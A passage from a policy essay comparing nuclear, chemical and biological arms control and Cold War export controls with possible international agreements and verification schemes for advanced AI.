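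Zaidi and Dafoe note two further changes. Baruch left mining and refining to private companies, which the Authority would only license and inspect, and he made a survey of uranium resources one of the first steps. American bomb-making would stop only after the whole system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with the opposite sequence. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty's taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, the Security Council would oversee the agreement, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have had to disarm before any serious controls existed.

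Each side was asking the other to give up its advantage first. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, described the Soviet view. He said that Moscow held only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. The quarrel over the veto mattered less because, as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out, no voting rule would settle whether the other powers should fight a great power that broke the treaty.

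The Soviet position softened in the autumn, at least on paper. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies. Soviet diplomats also accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. On 30 December ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's principles, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Kihss called the result an American triumph, but the report still had to go to the Security Council, where Moscow could block it. Talks continued without result. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Commission closed in 1952.

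### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Correcting one of them, such as Baruch's stubbornness over the veto, would have left the others in place.

The simplest explanation is that Stalin would never have agreed. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given the bomb up. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, and seems not to have much feared atomic bombs or an arms race. The cables are consistent with this, because they show only that he followed the negotiations closely, which he would also have done if he just wanted to deny Washington a propaganda victory.

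American support was weak too. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to match it, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies controlled the world's good uranium. Yet the Soviet economy was about fourteen times as large as the total cost of the American project. OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, reports that officials would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls while Soviet troops threatened Europe. As in the previous section's models, governments that did not expect a race to be very harmful had little reason to give up much to avoid one.

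Another explanation for the plan's failure would hold whoever was in charge. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers, while inspections light enough for Moscow to accept would not have ruled out a secret programme. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both governments.

The process was also muddled. Secrecy was so tight that one group of American war planners assumed in January 1946 that they had 196 bombs, when the real number was about seven. But Zaidi and Dafoe do not think a better-run process would have saved the plan. They say that would have taken very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, rough military equality between the two countries, or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

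*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That is true but incomplete, because the United States would have given up a weapon it had, while the Soviet Union would have given up the chance to get one. One case cannot show which cause mattered most, but the inequality between the two sides has the best support. It explains why they wanted the steps taken in a different order, and the first limits on their arsenals came only once the Soviet Union had nearly caught up.

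### An order built in pieces

In December 1953 President Eisenhower suggested to the United Nations that the nuclear powers donate uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful use. Under the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States gave dozens of countries training, materials or research reactors. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It never became the fuel bank Eisenhower described, and its best-known job is to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

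The IAEA owns no mines or power stations and cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. If the board finds that a country has broken its obligations, the board can report that country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Those measures are still subject to the veto that Baruch opposed.

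The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the inspectors much more to do. It is a bargain between the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and everyone else. The others promise never to acquire such weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Washington and Moscow worked out the text together at the height of the Cold War and placed most of its burden on other countries. They cooperated because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb.

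The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own weapons later, and in small steps. The first agreements, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers and restricted missile defences. Each side checked the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, so neither had to admit inspectors. The START I treaty, signed in 1991, reduced the arsenals, allowed short-notice inspections and placed inspectors at some sites around the clock. New START, in force with Russia from 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and relied on periodic inspections and data exchanges. Nobody in 1972 had designed this sequence, which resembles the emergent strategy that Popescu describes.

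In 1974 India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which lists equipment and materials that its members should sell only under safeguards. The group now has 48 member governments and works by consensus. It cannot punish a member that ignores the rules, and in 2008 it made an exception for India.

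### How inspectors count

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for a bomb. Reaching 4% takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from the used fuel.

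The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb, allowing for waste. The agency also sets targets for how quickly its inspectors should notice that this much has gone missing, with shorter targets for material that is closer to being usable in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Target for detection |
|---|---|---|
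| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there at the end. They use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits. The figures never match exactly because measurements are imperfect.

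To have a 95% chance of detecting that 8 kg of plutonium is missing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, inspectors must set the alarm threshold 1.64 standard errors above zero, and 8 kg must be another 1.64 standard errors above that. The standard error can therefore be at most about 2.4 kg (8 ÷ 3.29). If the standard error is 1% of the plutonium that passes through, the plant can handle only about 240 kg between stocktakings. A large reprocessing plant separates several tonnes a year, so inspectors cannot rely on bookkeeping alone and also need to watch the process while it runs.

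Bookkeeping also covers only what a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while its declared material passed inspection. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires countries to disclose far more about their nuclear industry. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take dust samples. About 140 countries have brought it into force. Under the protocol, inspectors look for hidden plants in countries that run their own nuclear industries, a task Barnard and colleagues had thought no inspectorate could do well enough.

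### Companies that sold reactors, and companies that sold centrifuges

The first bombs came from government programmes, but private companies soon sold much of the civilian technology. Reactor makers such as Westinghouse and General Electric in the United States, Kraftwerk Union in West Germany and Framatome in France competed for foreign orders, and some of their governments offered more sensitive technology to win business. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with reactors. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, then dropped both sales under American pressure. Governments could restrain this trade because there were few sellers, each sale was large and public, and most sales needed an export licence and often a state loan. In 2011 the main vendors published voluntary principles of conduct, which included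 selling power plants only to countries with IAEA safeguards, a condition the exporters' governments mostly required already.

Smaller firms were much harder to control. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took home designs for its centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. At first he bought parts in Europe for Pakistan's bomb programme. Later he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

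Libya's order involved a trading company in Dubai, engineers and workshops in Europe, Turkey and South Africa, and Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian manufacturer that said it believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry. Many of the firms handled only a few components, which looked like ordinary industrial goods, and the network could choose countries with weak controls. In October 2003 American and British intelligence agencies had a ship carrying the Malaysian parts diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. The Security Council then required every country to control such exports, but Iran already had its centrifuges.

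### The record up to 2026

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries by the 1970s. In 2026 there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 parties, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states, including Russia as the Soviet Union's successor. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

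The IAEA's board has found six countries in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only North Korea went on to build a bomb, though it was also the only one where the first clear warning came from the inspectors' own measurements. The other breaches were revealed by a war, a change of government, foreign intelligence or, in Iran's case, an exiled opposition group. Safeguards seem to have kept declared material out of weapons fairly well, but to have been much worse at finding secret programmes. They are also not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had less reason to want a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

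An agreement can fail even while inspections work, as the one with Iran did. In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues recount that the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, after which Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites that month, and the inspectors lost the access they needed to verify the stock. In 2026 the two countries went to war with Iran again.

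The limits on the American and Russian arsenals also lapsed when New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would stay within the numerical caps. Before the treaty expired, President Putin offered to keep to the caps for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called for a new treaty instead, and his administration wanted China included. Russia said later in February that it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. There are no inspections to verify this, and either side can abandon the limits without notice.

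The Hoover Institution paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) puts the world's total at about 12,300 nuclear warheads and rising, mainly because China is adding to its arsenal. That is still far below the peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

Nuclear controls depend on a scarce physical input. Uranium was never as scarce as Groves hoped, and the Soviet Union found enough of it, but nobody can build a first bomb without it. The nearest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which very few companies can make. However, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability as their methods improve. While eight kilograms of plutonium will mean much the same to an inspector in fifty years as it does now, any limit on computing power would therefore need frequent revision.

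AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. In 1946 the US government owned the bombs, the plants and most of the expertise, so it could offer to hand them over. The leading American AI models belong to private companies, so the government would have to regulate those companies or buy them out before it could make China a comparable offer, and the companies would have time to lobby against it.

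AI is also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. Spies and published science helped the Soviet Union build a bomb, but it still had to build reactors and refine plutonium, and its first test came four years after Hiroshima. A trained AI model is a computer file, so someone who steals it needs enough chips to run it but does not have to repeat the training. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it. Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos, its powerful 2026 model with hacking abilities, within six to eighteen months.

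The evidence of AI's dangers is also harder to see. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the risks of AI can seem subtle, theoretical or fantastic by comparison. Seismometers can detect nuclear tests, and satellites can photograph missile silos and large data centres. But satellite photographs don't reveal what the chips inside a data centre are computing, so an AI counterpart to nuclear inspection would need some other way to find out.

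AI's civilian value makes it harder to restrict than nuclear technology. Ferguson counts 436 working power reactors, and nuclear energy supplied 8.6% of the world's electricity in 2022. Governments could supervise that industry heavily without disturbing most businesses, whereas almost every industry already uses AI. But access to a more valuable technology is also a stronger reason to join an agreement, so the treaty's exchange of restraint for civilian benefits might work better for AI than it did for reactors.

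Zaidi and Dafoe raise another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which may be the most serious one for any deal between the leading powers. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so nuclear powers could accept limits. They see no similar point at which a country would gain little from more advanced AI. Some strategists expect the threat of sabotage to keep AI rivals in a similar balance, but that balance would depend on threats against unfinished projects, and finished systems might never stop adding to a country's power.

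Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. Nuclear history supports that as a claim about what governments will accept. But partial enforcement did not stop five more countries from building bombs: Israel shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea afterwards. The world survived this, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, as many supporters of a halt believe, the same success rate would be too low.

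### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson admits that the nuclear analogy is imperfect, but thinks 2026 resembles the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. Mythos had found serious flaws in widely used software, one of them 27 years old, and China had nothing like it. He thinks Beijing might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack and act first. Its easiest move would be to claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare Washington to resist. Doing so could give Beijing control over TSMC's chip factories.

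He argues that both governments therefore need détente, the Cold War term for a deliberate easing of tension. China is behind and vulnerable. The United States spends more on interest than on defence, has used up many of its missiles in Iran, and cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race. He wants them to use their joint lead to keep others from acquiring models like Mythos, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb in the late 1960s. He also wants the leading AI companies to bind themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

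But the same history suggests that a weaker country will refuse. In 1946 the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable, and it responded by building a bomb. Ferguson himself says that Soviet leaders would not discuss limits until they had caught up. He expects China to behave differently because it is exposed to an American attack, but so was the Soviet Union. A freeze would also preserve the American lead, and Anthropic had said publicly in May 2026 that American policy should lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese officials who read that would have good reason to see arms control as a way of keeping China behind.

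Ferguson also contrasts Truman's self-restraint with the belligerence of Washington today. Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the 1940s is less reassuring. Several American generals favoured striking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and according to one listener, the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too. The United States held back partly because it lacked the means. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and poor intelligence about where to drop them. This weakens Ferguson's contrast, but it makes his worry about a country that does have the means somewhat more plausible.

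Time may be the bigger problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, when five countries had tested the bomb. If others can match a model within eighteen months, negotiators would have to work far faster or keep moving the threshold upwards. Ferguson also does not explain how either government would check the other. He compares the companies to five mafia families that no regulator could restrain, but then asks them for a binding agreement without saying who would enforce it.

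The pact to keep powerful models from spreading to third parties has the best precedent of anything in his proposal. Washington and Moscow agreed to a similar pact on nuclear weapons while still adding to their own arsenals, because each feared new nuclear states more than it valued helping its friends get the bomb. Beijing would have to make a similar choice about AI. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and the pact would require the government to stop them once those models reached the agreed level.

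## Chemical and biological weapons: two bans, one with inspections

Nuclear inspectors deal with a small industry and two rare materials. Poison gas and germ weapons are harder to police because the chemical and drug industries use much of the same equipment and many of the same ingredients. Most governments have nevertheless banned both, with no exception for countries that already had them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit private factories around the world. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The difference is partly scientific and partly commercial. American chemical companies helped write the inspection rules for chemicals, while American drug companies fought similar rules for biology.

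### How inspectors check chemical companies

The chemical convention defines a weapon by its purpose, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. Because inspectors cannot see a purpose, the treaty also lists the most important chemicals in three "schedules", with stricter rules for those that have fewer civilian uses. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for the United Nations, gives the criteria for each schedule.

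| Schedule | Examples | Civilian use | Main limit or reporting threshold | Trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Little or none | One tonne per country in total | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Some | Companies report most of them above one tonne a year | Banned |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large, for example in plastics | Companies report production above 30 tonnes a year | Allowed with a promise about end use |

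Companies must also report plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most other organic chemicals, because such plants might be able to switch to making weapons. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Each company reports to an office of its own government, which passes the information to the OPCW. Inspectors visit some of the sites and compare the equipment and records with what the company declared. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals gets 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days, while a Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice and a one-day visit.

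These visits are rare. Around 2013, there were about 5,400 declared industrial sites in 80 countries, and the OPCW normally plans 241 industry inspections a year. If every site were equally likely to get a visit, each would be inspected about once every 22 years. Inspectors go to the riskier plants more often. The programme shrank to 200 visits a year during the pandemic, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed a budget that restores the full number in 2027.

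The treaty allows challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot settle. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No country has ever asked for one. A government that requested an inspection would have to reveal its suspicions, and if the inspectors arrived after the evidence was gone, a guilty country would look innocent.

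An annex to the treaty protects trade secrets. Inspectors may collect only the information they need, and their secrecy agreements bind them for five years after they leave the job. Under a practice called managed access, the host of a challenge inspection can cover equipment, lock away papers and log off computers, as long as it tries to answer the suspicion another way. A 1998 US law goes further. It lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and keeps samples from leaving the country. If other governments passed the same law, the right to demand a challenge inspection would have little effect.

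### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

Starting in the 1980s, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade body, worked with the negotiators. Its members advised on which chemicals to list and how to protect secrets, and some opened their plants for trial inspections.

The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, had killed thousands of people. Western firms had also sold Iraq and Libya materials for making poison gas. Inspections let honest companies show that they were different from these firms.

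They also had sales to protect. The treaty was going to take effect in April 1997 whether or not the United States joined, and three years later its members would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in exports. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, objected that nobody could verify the treaty and that the most dangerous countries would not join it. The association lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it 74 to 26, five days before it took effect.

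The companies helped with the treaty but also shaped its rules, so most plants only had to fill in a short form and would seldom see an inspector. A stricter treaty would have caught more cheating but might have lost the industry's support.

### Destroyed stockpiles and hidden ones

By August 2025, OPCW inspectors had made 3,518 visits to weapons sites and 4,891 to industrial ones. They had confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that members had declared. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Fourteen countries had also declared 97 chemical weapons factories, and they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. Four countries remain outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

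All these totals depend on what governments chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, and inspectors confirmed in January 2016 that all the declared stock was gone. But they never believed the declaration was complete. Syria amended it 20 times, and 19 of the inspectors' 26 questions were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Meanwhile, investigators identified 20 incidents of actual or probable chemical weapons use, 14 of them involving chlorine. OPCW and UN teams attributed several attacks to Syrian forces and others to the Islamic State.

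Russia vetoed action by the UN Security Council, so the heaviest penalty the OPCW's members imposed was suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021. No member had been punished this way before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). In May 2026, with help from Syria's new government, inspectors confirmed their suspicions, finding more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin and thousands of pages of documents, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* Syria regained its voting rights in July.

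The inspectors correctly judged that Syria was lying, but they still did not get into the hidden sites, and no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection. Even so, Syria's government gave up more than 1,300 tons of poison under the treaty while it was at war. An arrangement without inspectors would probably have achieved much less.

Russia is the other main case. According to the British government, Russian agents used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Members responded by adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since they were written. The United States has also determined that Russian forces used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW at first called the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and that Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council.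 Later in 2024 OPCW laboratories found riot gas, which the treaty bans in war, in samples from the front line, but they did not say who had used it.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The weapons were slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them. Britain had suggested a separate treaty on biological weapons because talks on chemical weapons were stuck on inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. Western governments had already decided that they could do without biological weapons, so they settled for a ban without inspections.

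A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where permanent members hold a veto. Since 1987 members have also been expected to file yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but many do not. The convention's support unit had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues wrote.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and the next year set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. Behind this cover, more than 50,000 people worked on weapons, produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only when two of its scientists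 defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Wasil and colleagues say the programme went undetected because the treaty had no verification and relied on countries' own reports. Inspectors might still have missed a lot, since fermenters for anthrax and vaccines look alike. But when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat laboratories in 1991, knowing from Pasechnik where to look, they saw signs of weapons work, including a chamber for testing explosives with germs.

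### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

In 1991 the members asked a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study ways to verify the ban. A second group began negotiating a protocol in 1995 and by 2001 had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would have declared their main biodefence laboratories and certain other sites, such as large vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random and investigated suspected breaches anywhere.

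The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug companies' trade body, opposed random visits. It would accept only investigations of a specific suspicion, and only if the treaty's governing council voted for them first. A drug company's most valuable secrets include its strains of microbes and the conditions in which it grows them. If an inspector stole a few cells, a competitor could grow as many as it needed, which it could not do with a stolen sample of a solvent. The companies also feared that a mere accusation of weapons work would ruin a firm's name. Visits by Russian officials to Pfizer sites in 1994, under a separate agreement with Washington and London, strengthened the industry's resistance.

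In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and any attempt to repair it. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". He also said that visits would endanger commercial secrets and American biodefence work, and that the protocol would weaken export controls on sensitive biology. In September the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, officials had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same, and an inspector would have had trouble telling it from one built to make weapons.

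The United States objected that the protocol would catch too little and expose too much. These objections are consistent, because if visits are unlikely to catch a cheat, even a modest risk to secrets may not be worth taking. The government had enough reasons of its own that it might have rejected the protocol even with the drug industry's consent. But with the industry opposed, no powerful domestic group had much to gain from defending it.

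### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Members did not agree to discuss verification again until 2022, when they set up a new working group. In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that diplomats should treat the proposal as a political opening, although no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem alone.

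Very little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an account by a disarmament specialist who attended the December meetings in Geneva, reports that the United States published no plan. A senior American official spoke there about using AI to help with paperwork and to flag worrying research. He said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures" and called for new thinking, but he proposed no system. The working group failed to finish its report that month, and Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

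The talks went better in August 2026. By then, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including nearly all the wording on what future verification talks might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because the group works by consensus and no part of the report is final until all of it is agreed. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. An Italian ambassador warned that without agreement the whole process could implode.

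The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates the treaty still had no way to verify compliance. Even a successful session would not provide one immediately, because the draft proposes another working group, which would then begin to develop the measures.

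### When being inspected pays

A company gains from an inspection treaty if inspections cost it less than staying outside the treaty would. The cost includes staff time, lost production and the risk that a trade secret leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chemical firm earns $4 million a year from exports that would be blocked if it stayed outside. It is inspected once every five years. Each inspection costs $200,000 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a process worth $100 million, an expected loss of another $100,000. Inspections then cost the firm an average of $60,000 a year, far less than the $4 million it would lose by staying outside.

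Suppose a drug firm has a strain worth $5 billion and each visit carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing it. The expected loss is $50 million per visit, or $10 million a year. The firm might still agree to inspections if refusing would shut it out of markets that earn it more than that. But the Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force for a quarter of a century by 2001, did not ban trade with outsiders, and American drug companies lost no sales when the protocol failed. They also needed inspections less to win public trust, since people associated them with cures and a government regulator already approved their products.

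Chemical companies had safer secrets than drug companies and more to lose by refusing inspection, so public spirit alone does not explain why they accepted it. A trade penalty might have changed the drug companies' decision, but it would have had to be large, and governments would have had to be willing to impose it on their own firms. The same considerations apply to outside audits of AI companies, whose trained models are at least as valuable as a drug firm's strains and easier to copy.

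### What the 2024 comparison concludes for AI

Wasil and colleagues compare these two conventions with nuclear safeguards, the American-Russian START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. Their main conclusion is that an AI agreement will need strong verification, perhaps including data-centre inspections and chips that report unauthorised code. They think countries will tolerate more intrusion if they believe AI is more dangerous. They also recommend giving leading AI powers extra weight in decisions, sharing AI's benefits with members, and hiring enough technical experts to keep the rules current. They warn that the chemical inspectorate, like the nuclear one, depends on the Security Council for serious enforcement.

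The Syrian case supports their warning about enforcement. Their conclusion about verification is also plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it seems. They attribute the OPCW's effectiveness partly to its power to make challenge inspections, which nobody has ever used. That power may have deterred some cheating, but there is no direct way to tell.

Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones, which is one reason the biological convention has no inspectorate. The lack of inspectors therefore cannot fully explain its poor record at detection. Members of the chemical convention, which does have inspectors, have repeatedly used the banned weapons in recent wars. CBW Events credits the biological convention with a major part in keeping germ weapons from becoming widespread, though the weapons' unpredictability probably helped too. A ban can hold fairly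 well without inspectors when few governments want the weapon, but nearly every government wants AI, so this example offers little reassurance about a ban on AI.

### Are AI models more like chemicals or germs?

An inspector's chance of catching a violation depends on how much material it takes, how visible it is and how clearly a finding proves guilt. For AI, these factors change once a developer finishes training a model.

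| | Chemical weapons | Germ weapons | Training a frontier model | Running a finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | Tonnes for a military stockpile | A vial, which can grow | Many thousands of chips for weeks or months | A storage drive and some servers |
| Signs from outside | Plants, bunkers, deliveries | Few | Large buildings, power and cooling | Few |
| What a sample or test proves | A nerve agent has almost no lawful use | Vaccine research may need the same germ | Little, without the code or the chips' records | What the model did in that test |
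| Hiding the evidence | Slow, and traces can last for years | Quick | Records can vanish, buildings cannot | Almost instant |

Training a large AI model is closer in scale to making chemical weapons than biological ones. A government would struggle to hide the purchase of the chips needed, as it would the ingredients for a thousand tonnes of nerve gas. The finished model is easier to hide and in that respect is more like a germ. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

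AI is closer to biological weapons than to chemical weapons in what an inspector could prove. Fluegel explains that some experts think true verification of the biological ban may be impossible because legitimate research and a hidden weapons programme use the same equipment and processes, so an observer cannot immediately tell them apart. Similarly, a data centre that trains a medical model looks the same as one that trains a model for cyberattacks. An AI treaty could partly avoid this problem by banning training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose, since inspectors would then only need to measure how much computing took place.

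Trade secrets need not rule out inspections. Developers could keep their models on their own machines and let inspectors test them there, much as managed access lets a chemical plant cover its equipment. Inspections would then expose fewer secrets, though inspectors would still need some way to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

The advantage of counting chips will probably shrink, because better training methods let developers build increasingly dangerous models under any fixed limit. If governments lower the limit to keep up, inspectors will have to watch many more and smaller sites. Their work would then resemble searching for biological weapons more than inspecting chemical plants.

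## Export controls: from the Cold War committee to AI chips

Governments use export controls to forbid their companies to sell certain goods to certain countries, or to make them apply for a licence first. An export control appeals to governments that cannot get a treaty with a rival because it requires only the cooperation of the rival's suppliers, not the rival's consent. But the suppliers usually operate in several countries, and a ban does little unless all their governments keep similar rules and the companies obey them. The United States and its allies have tried export controls twice against a major rival, first to keep military technology from the Soviet Union and now to keep AI chips from China.

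### CoCom: everyone had to agree and nobody could punish

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began in 1949 and met in Paris. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty. Members kept three common lists, covering nuclear goods, weapons, and industrial goods with military uses. They had to agree unanimously to add an item or to grant an "exception", which let a member sell a listed item to a communist country. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws. CoCom had about a dozen staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 a year and no power to punish anyone.

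At first the United States could insist on what it wanted. A 1951 law threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and western Europe needed the aid. Bown (2023) recounts in *The Return of Export Controls* that by the 1980s Europe and Japan had advanced manufacturers of their own and wanted shorter lists of controlled goods. They also suspected Washington of wording the lists to catch their products and spare those of American competitors.

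The Americans had grievances too. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, asked to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because French companies were already selling similar machines without asking CoCom. CoCom turned down the American request because France had never admitted to the sales. The Soviet Union got its presses, and Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the order.

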